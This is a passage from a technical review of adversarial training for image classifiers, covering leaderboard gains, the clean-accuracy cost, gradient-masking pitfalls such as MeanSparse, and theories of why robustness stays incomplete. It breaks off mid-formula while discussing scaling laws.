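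Selecting high-scoring errors improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random selection and by 40% to 45% more than DeepGini, which implies that random selection also beat DeepGini. This fits the idea that errors deep in the wrong class make better training data than errors near the boundary. But the benefit over random selection is modest. If random errors raised accuracy by 40 points, high-scoring ones would raise it by 44 to 47. The held-out test images were made against the old network, so the methods might rank differently under new attacks on the retrained networks.

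### Why a fixed set leaves errors behind

Accuracy on held-out errors can rise sharply while a fresh attack succeeds almost as often as before. Suppose the permitted changes to a photograph include 100 separate regions of errors, and retraining fixes each region with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and real regions wouldn't be independent. A held-out error lies in one region, so the retrained network gets it right 90% of the time. A fresh attack needs only one unfixed region. The chance that all 100 are fixed is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with ten regions, it is only 35%.

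Incomplete coverage could therefore explain part of the gap that Thakur and colleagues measured between accuracy on held-out DeepFool images and accuracy under a fresh attack.

Retraining can also create new errors. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move any score by 0.96. This is enough to lower a cat's score from 0.5 to −0.46, which the classifier labels "dog", but it can raise a dog's score of −1.2 only to −0.24, which is still labeled "dog". A developer who searches for errors therefore finds an altered cat and no altered dog. The simplest way to correct the altered cat is to add 0.47 to the constant $b$, which raises its score to 0.01. But this also raises the original dog's score to −0.73, so an attack can now take it to 0.23, which the classifier labels "cat".

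The altered dog can't be in the collected set, because the classifier got it right when the developer searched for errors. The unaltered dog is in the original training data, but the classifier still gets it right, so training does little to push the boundary back. A neural network can bend its boundary in one place without shifting it everywhere, but any region it adds to one class is still taken from another. Dong and colleagues similarly explain their results by suggesting that retraining may in effect produce a new model.

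### Repeating the round

A second search would find the altered dog, and the developer could then retrain on both the altered cat and the altered dog. Changing $b$ alone could not make the classifier get both right, because the cat requires raising $b$ by more than 0.46 and the dog requires raising it by less than 0.24. The weights would have to change, either to make the classifier respond less to small changes or to move cats and dogs further apart. The first round did not require this because raising $b$ was enough.

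This is the reasoning behind RobOT's loop, which keeps all earlier errors in the dataset while it searches for new ones. The loop could also take fairly little compute, since ten rounds would need a tenth of the searches that adversarial training needs for 100 passes through the same data. But Wang and colleagues retrained each network in their results for only one round, starting from the original network, so their experiments don't show whether the loop works.

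Using more errors in one round of retraining helps, but less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, searching four times as long found about four times as many errors, and the gain on the fixed test set doubled from 34 to 68 points. On CIFAR-10, a similar increase raised the gain only from 19 to 27 points. Closing most of the remaining gap on colour photographs would take a far larger set, and all its errors would still be ones the network made before retraining.

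Wang and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the retrained networks, which could have served as a fresh attack, but they used the resulting examples to study the loss and did not report how often the attacks succeeded. The loss was flatter around examples for networks that had trained on more errors, which they treat as a sign of robustness. It may well be, but the loss would also look flat under a gradient attack if the network's gradients were masked. Running AutoAttack after each round would show whether the errors are disappearing or only becoming harder to find.

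## How much does adversarial training gain and cost on image benchmarks?

The best adversarially trained networks now label about 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network labels 0% correctly under the same attack. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained networks label 71% of images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. However, the leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score. It uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, instead of sliding small filters across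 the image. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a score well above any on the leaderboard, using a training scheme called AdvXL.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
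| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL's largest network | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best in July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

### Where the gains came from

The next table traces the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, starting with Mądry and colleagues' network. Each year is that of the conference or preprint listed on the leaderboard. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is how many times wider they are than in a basic network.

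| Year | What was new | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
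| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by nearly 30 points in six years, but most rows reflect several changes at once. Some comparisons within a single paper separate the effects of these changes better.

The nine-point gain seems to come from the TRADES loss, since the network design stayed the same, though part of it may have come from when training stopped. An entry from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reached 53.42% with plain PGD training stopped early, although it used a wider network.

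*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports two WideResNet-70-16 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 alone and one trained with additional photographs. The additional photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

Later networks used synthetic images from generative models instead of the photographs. The generator behind the 2023 entry was trained on CIFAR-10's own training images, so no new photographs were needed. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic data. With real images only, it scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under PGD with 40 steps. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. Leaving out the real images lowered robust accuracy by only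 0.2 points.

Network size also affects robust accuracy, though less. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks with 100 million synthetic images and reached robust accuracies of 58.50% with an 18-layer network, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16.

Large networks also need longer training. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes. Switching to a larger transformer added 0.9 points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2. Using the larger one and training it five times as long added 3.7 points, more than the two separate gains combined.

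AdvXL's results on ImageNet, measured with 20-step PGD, follow a similar pattern. A fairly small transformer trained on ImageNet alone scored 52.5%, and a larger one scored 54.7%. A third, about twice the size of the second, scored only 0.2 points higher. When Wang and colleagues trained the second network on a more varied collection of 13 million images, without showing it more images in total, it scored 56.1%. Training it for longer raised the score to 58.3%. A larger network trained with over a billion captioned web images scored 68.2%.

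Clean accuracy also rose, from 73.0% to 83.3%. To limit the computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then trained briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Their largest network, with a billion parameters, still took about twelve times as much computation as the previous record holder.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, is designed to make an adversarially trained network more robust after training. It inserts an operation that replaces any internal value close to its usual average with that average. The idea is that these small deviations carry little information about the label but give an attacker many places to hide a perturbation.

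MeanSparse appeared to make Bartoldson and colleagues' network more robust. Adding it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.6%. *VanillaBench* therefore lists the modified network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

But an operation that flattens small deviations also flattens the gradient, just as rounding the brightness values does. Running PGD with Athalye and colleagues' workaround, which ignores the operation when computing the gradient, lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. Another CIFAR-10 network showed the same pattern, with 71.07% originally, an apparent 72.08% with MeanSparse, and 68.94% once the workaround was used. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.66% for the original network, 44.78% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, and 42.25% with MeanSparse under the stronger attack.

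In all three cases the gain was apparently due to gradient masking. The leaderboard's best ImageNet network, which scored 62.12%, also uses MeanSparse. A network of the same design without MeanSparse scored 59.6%. The 2.5-point difference is suspect until someone runs the same attack on the leading network.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy but not the accuracy ordinary training would have achieved. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. It subtracts the accuracy of several ordinary classifiers from each robust model's clean accuracy. One of these classifiers has the same architecture as the robust model. Others come from the public score tables on Papers with Code, including the best ordinary classifier, the median one, and the best one available in the year the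 robust model appeared.

The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Models | Same architecture | Median ordinary classifier | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −11.4 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −24.3 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −9.5 | −17.9 |

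Comparing an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one of the same architecture estimates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. Comparing it with the best ordinary classifier shows how much accuracy a deployer gives up if they could have used any ordinary model, including much larger ones.

The adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, which is 2.1 points below *VanillaBench*'s figure for the same architecture but 6.3 points below the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%. On ImageNet, the median and best references are 8.4 points apart because the public table includes models with accuracies from 91.0% down to 38.1%, the lowest belonging to a model trained on only a handful of examples.

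About half of the same-architecture figures use a related architecture, because nobody had published a score for the exact architecture with ordinary training. WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-10 gap barely changes (7.9 points), but the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

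The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how the networks were trained. *VanillaBench* reports 96.0% accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench's own copy scores 94.78%. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose the older of two published sets of ordinary networks, so a comparison with the improved set would probably show a larger loss. The strongest robust networks on CIFAR-10 were trained on millions of synthetic images that were not used to train their ordinary counterparts, and those images might have improved the ordinary networks too.

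However, the averages include old and unusual models. One CIFAR-10 model, built for provable robustness, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier and about half the gap for all 98 models. Someone choosing a network today should expect to lose less than 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. The loss is still large on CIFAR-100, where even the ten most robust models are 21 points below the best ordinary classifier.

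### When the trade is worth making

Whether this cost is worth paying depends mostly on how many inputs are attacked. Suppose a deployer has to choose between two WideResNet-28-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images, giving it a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. Their accuracies translate into these numbers of errors:

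| Training | Errors per 10,000 ordinary inputs | Errors per 10,000 attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 522 | 10,000 |
| Adversarial | 756 | 3,269 |

Adversarial training adds 234 errors per 10,000 ordinary inputs and removes 6,731 per 10,000 attacked ones. If a share $p$ of all inputs is attacked, the two networks make equally many errors when

$$234\,(1-p) = 6731\,p, \qquad p = \frac{234}{234 + 6731} \approx 3.4\% .$$

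The robust network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one if more than about one input in 30 is attacked. With 1% of inputs attacked, it makes 781 errors per 10,000 inputs, compared with 617 for the ordinary network. With 10% attacked, it makes 1,007, compared with 1,470 for the ordinary network.

This threshold depends a good deal on which ordinary classifier is the reference. If the deployer could instead use the best one, which makes 50 errors per 10,000, the threshold would be 9.5%. For the average network in *VanillaBench*, compared with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, it is about 12% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. These three figures assume that the ordinary classifiers get every attacked input wrong, as RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network does.

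The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold for the two WideResNets drops from 3.4% to 0.35%. An attack on a filter that blocks illegal images may do far more harm than an ordinary error, while an attack on a photo album that sorts pets may do no more harm than any other mistake.

The threshold also depends on assumptions about the attacker. AutoAttack requires access to the weights, and an attacker without that access would fool the ordinary network less often, which would raise the threshold. An attacker who changes pixels by more than 8/255 might fool both networks every time, and the robust network would then have no advantage to offset its extra errors.

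Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that attackers submit every image they alter. An attacker who has the weights can test altered images privately and submit only those that cause errors. Either network would then misclassify every attacked image it received, and adversarial training would help only by making such images harder to find. After adversarial training, about a third of images can still be altered to cause an error. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried five images would find at least one error 86% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore a better guide when attackers must alter a particular image than when any successful image will do.

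### Winning back clean accuracy

Several methods recover some of the lost clean accuracy. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with those of similar networks. It compares the two mixed classifiers with an adversarially trained network that has the same listed design as their robust half and uses the same amount of synthetic data.

| Method | Clean, without → with | Robust, without → with |
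|---|---|---|
| Lower $\beta$ in TRADES | 93.39% → 95.21% | 70.98% → 71.22% |
| Mixed classifiers, MixedNUTS | 93.25% → 95.19% | 70.69% → 69.71% |
| Mixed classifiers, adaptive smoothing | 93.25% → 95.23% | 70.69% → 68.06% |
| Alignment with a diffusion model | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

The easiest way to recover some clean accuracy is to adjust the coefficient $\beta$, which sets how heavily TRADES penalises predictions that change under attack. Earlier work had found that 5 worked best for WideResNets. Wu and colleagues found that lowering it to 2 raised their vision transformer's clean accuracy by 1.8 points without reducing its robustness. So some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness can come from using a setting that suited a different network.

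Mixed classifiers run an ordinary and a robust network on the same input and take a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and an attacked picture of a cat makes the ordinary network assign 99% to "dog". If the robust network assigns 90% to "cat", the average for "cat" is 54% and the answer is right. At 70%, the average is 42% and the answer is wrong. The robust network therefore needs high confidence when it is right, but it also needs low confidence when it is wrong, so that the ordinary network can outweigh it on unaltered images.

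MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's raw scores to widen this difference in confidence, without retraining either network. Adaptive smoothing instead trains a further network to set the weight $\alpha$ for each input. MixedNUTS makes 194 fewer errors per 10,000 ordinary inputs than the robust network in the comparison, and 98 more per 10,000 attacked ones. By the same calculation, it is the better choice when fewer than about two thirds of inputs are attacked. But it runs two networks on every input, and the training data for its ordinary network included photographs from outside CIFAR-10, which probably explains some of the gain.

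*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) uses a diffusion model to guide adversarial training, because such a model must learn what an image shows in order to remove noise from it. During training, an already trained diffusion model receives a slightly noisy copy of each image, while the classifier receives the attacked copy. A small extra network translates the classifier's internal values into the diffusion model's format, and an added loss term rewards agreement between the translated values and the diffusion model's own. After training, the deployer needs only the classifier and can discard the other two networks.

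Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model helps most when data are scarce. Without synthetic images, it raised a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% on clean images and from 55.27% to 57.71% under AutoAttack. With 20 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 gained only 0.7 points on clean images and 0.6 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images and added 4 million synthetic ones, clean accuracy rose from 74.40% to 76.30% and robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%. When they replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images, robust accuracy fell below that of the network without alignment, so the benefit seems to depend on learning to generate images, not just on seeing noise.

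In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the attack on only those training images that a change of less than 0.8/255 could push into the wrong class. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images badly damaged robustness. A plausible reason is that images so close to the decision boundary are very hard to protect against changes ten times as large, so training on the full attack distorts the boundary while adding little robustness. Their method keeps the weak attack for these images and adds a consistency term. It attacks two differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image, blends them, and trains the network to match its output for the blend to the average of its outputs for the unattacked copies.

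In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones, each with its own settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their weights. The first two copies periodically restart from that average, but only from partway through training, because the average of two poorly trained networks could be a bad starting point for both. Only the averaged network is used after training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with ordinary adversarial training.

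## Why does adversarial training stop short of full robustness?

Even the best adversarially trained network mislabels a quarter of CIFAR-10's test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. The difficulty is usually with images the network didn't train on. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 until the network correctly labelled almost all 50,000 training images under attack. On test images, it scored about 87% without an attack but only 47% under one. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% under attack, with little difference between training and test digits.

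Researchers have blamed the shortfall on too little data, too much training, networks that are too small, and a conflict between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of data, robust learning takes many more examples than ordinary learning. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers,

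$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta$ is an unknown list of numbers, each roughly 1 in size, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed lies between

$$c_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

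where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Below the lower limit, no learning method does much better than guessing.

Some invented numbers show why. Let $d$ be 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ be +1 or −1, the noise have a standard deviation of 5, and the budget be 0.4. A classifier that uses one training example as its weights gives new inputs of class +1 an average score of 10,000, with a spread of about 2,550, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. Their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the average score by 0.4 times that, or about 16,300, to −6,300. If the classifier averages ten training examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the sum falls to about 15,100. The attack then lowers the average score by about 6,000, to 4,000, and the classifier is still right more than 99.9% of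 the time.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either −1 or +1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, and when Schmidt and colleagues built rounding into their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. Rounding made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

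Most of the extra examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the Gaussian model and then tried it on photographs, using a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

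Adding 500,000 extra photographs to the training data raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Under AutoAttack, the gain over TRADES alone was still more than six points. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues gained 4 to 10 points by training on 531,000 extra images with the labels removed. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar theoretical conclusion for Gaussian data.

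Extra images don't improve robustness without adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on the same 500,000 photographs had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The images also have to be relevant. In Carmon and colleagues' theory, if only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, which means four times as many inputs in total.

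The success of synthetic images complicates this explanation. The generator behind the 2023 leaderboard entry had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so its 50 million images can't add information about cats and trucks that the originals lacked. Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit applies to every learning method, including one that trains a generator first. If the photographs were too few for any method to reach 70% robust accuracy, synthetic images couldn't have changed that. Adversarial training on the originals alone must therefore have left much of their information unused. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with a network trained only on synthetic images.

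### Training for too long

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy throughout training. On CIFAR-10 it peaked soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) first dropped. After that, the network kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images, which is called robust overfitting. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD.

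| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to use the network saved at its best epoch. This changed the ranking of training methods. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES against the same attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the progress that researchers had credited to new training methods apparently came from early stopping.

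Picking the best epoch by its test score would overstate the result, so Rice and colleagues also used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1%, almost the same as the best epoch's 53.3%. Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalising large weights gave at most 47.0%, masking part of each image 51.2%, and blending pairs of images 50.9%. Only extra unlabelled photographs combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 59.8%, which fits the view that there is too little training data.

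Early stopping avoids the decline but doesn't explain why peak robust accuracy is so low. Even at its best epoch, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of attacked images.

It is also unclear why overfitting does so much harm here, since ordinary networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that overfitting can be harmless in adversarial training too, at least for a very simplified transformer. In their model, one patch of each image carries a class signal of strength $\|\mu\|$ and the other patches contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and the attacker's budget $\tau$ for each patch is smaller than the signal, training can push the robust training loss almost to zero while the robust test error stays below

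$$\exp\!\Big(-K\,\big(1 - \tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

where $K$ grows with the number of dimensions and the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose $K = 10$. With no attack, the limit on the error is 0.005%. With a budget half as large as the signal it is 8%, and at 80% of the signal it is 67%, which guarantees very little.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies very wide networks trained in the ordinary way to predict a number rather than a class, using training values that contain random errors. With early stopping, the error under attack shrinks as fast as any method could achieve, but it grows without limit if training continues until the network reproduces every noisy value.

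The random errors probably account for much of the difference. If a network fits a wrong value exactly, its output must change sharply near that training point, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into the area where it changes. Zhang and colleagues' training labels are always correct, so their network has no such errors to fit. Some labels on real photographs are wrong or doubtful, and adversarial training forces the network to give each of these labels to the whole region around its photograph. That could make overfitting harmful, though neither proof covers the networks Rice and colleagues trained.

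The way adversarial training updates the model may also make full robustness harder to reach. Sabelli (2026) showed in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that, for a linear model, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust solution, even when the data contain no noise.

### A conflict with clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs somewhat, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this may be unavoidable. They constructed a task in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be calculated exactly. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, say, 900, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the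 label and a variance of 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. Moving each weak feature against the label shifts their average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack, while one that averages the weak features is almost perfect without the attack and almost always wrong under it.

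The conflict remains even if the classifier combines the features. After the attack, 95% of class +1 inputs have a strong feature pointing to +1 and weak features that look exactly like those of class −1. The same is true of the 5% of unaltered class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell these two groups apart, so if it answers +1, it gets the attacked inputs right and the unaltered ones wrong. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

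In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubted that photographs force a choice between accuracy and robustness. People label both the original and the slightly altered pictures correctly, so a classifier that is accurate and robust must exist, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent very complicated functions. Raghunathan and colleagues blamed the limited number of training examples instead, and showed that adding correctly labeled data can make a model worse.

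A small case shows how. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. From the single example $(0, 0, 1)$ with value 1, it learns $y = x_3$. Now add the correct example $(1, 1, 0)$, also with value 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3 .$$

The weight on $x_1$ has improved, but the weight on $x_2$, which was right, is now wrong. If $x_2$ has a variance of 10 in new data and $x_1$ a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. One more example that determined the weight on $x_2$ would remove the error. In the same way, adversarial training adds correct examples close to the training images, and fitting them can disturb the network's answers elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found in a similar toy problem that more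 examples reduce this side effect.

Experimental results seem to conflict on how the amount of training data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it as they added more. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Both findings can be true if the loss first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in one simple model when the attacker's changes are small, and that the loss never disappears when the changes are large enough to alter the correct answer.

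Robust self-training gives more direct evidence. Raghunathan and colleagues compared these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same network design.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, extra unlabelled photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 63.1% |

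The extra photographs raised both robustness and accuracy, so the two are not simply opposed. The photographs also narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between PGD training and ordinary training, from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both methods used them. For some kinds of change, training for robustness did not lower clean accuracy at all. A network trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image had 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

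Limited data therefore seem to explain much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, where the most robust networks, trained on millions of synthetic images, now classify about 94% to 96% of unaltered images correctly. Some conflict between robustness and accuracy probably remains. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images showed that such patterns help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, so a network that doesn't use them may lose some accuracy however much data it is trained on.

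### Networks that are too small

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of a network that fits its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, more closely than the noise in the data justifies. Then, apart from constants and logarithms,

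$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Fitting $n$ values takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. A model with only 50,000 parameters would have to be about 55 times as steep as one with 154 million.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function matches random labels. For data spread out in many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry, so its chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ different functions. For one of them to match, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

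Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with results from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. They used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because digits vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels allow, and calculated that robustness would require one to ten million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. Nobody knows the right effective dimension or noise level, and the theorem concerns $L_2$ distance and training error, while the experiments measured $L_\infty$ robustness on test images.

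Network size can't be the only obstacle on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, more than $nd$ even if every pixel value counts as a separate dimension, but it reached only 57% robust accuracy without extra photographs. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a size that smooth fitting requires but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust.

The assumption about the data also matters a lot. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) showed that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. Without isoperimetry, the lower limit on steepness becomes proportional to $n^{1/d}$. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the limit hardly depends on the number of images.

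Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows one connection. If a smooth model fits noisy training values too closely, its robust error on new data must exceed its robust error on the training data by a calculable amount, because no model can predict the noise in new values. For small budgets, this links the law of robustness to robust overfitting. But the number of parameters appears in the paper's results only with an added assumption such as isoperimetry. The case for much larger networks therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has established for photographs.

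### What more scale could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness improves with size and extrapolated from the results. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and each network saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) ranging from 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is 0 when these match.

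They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack,

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

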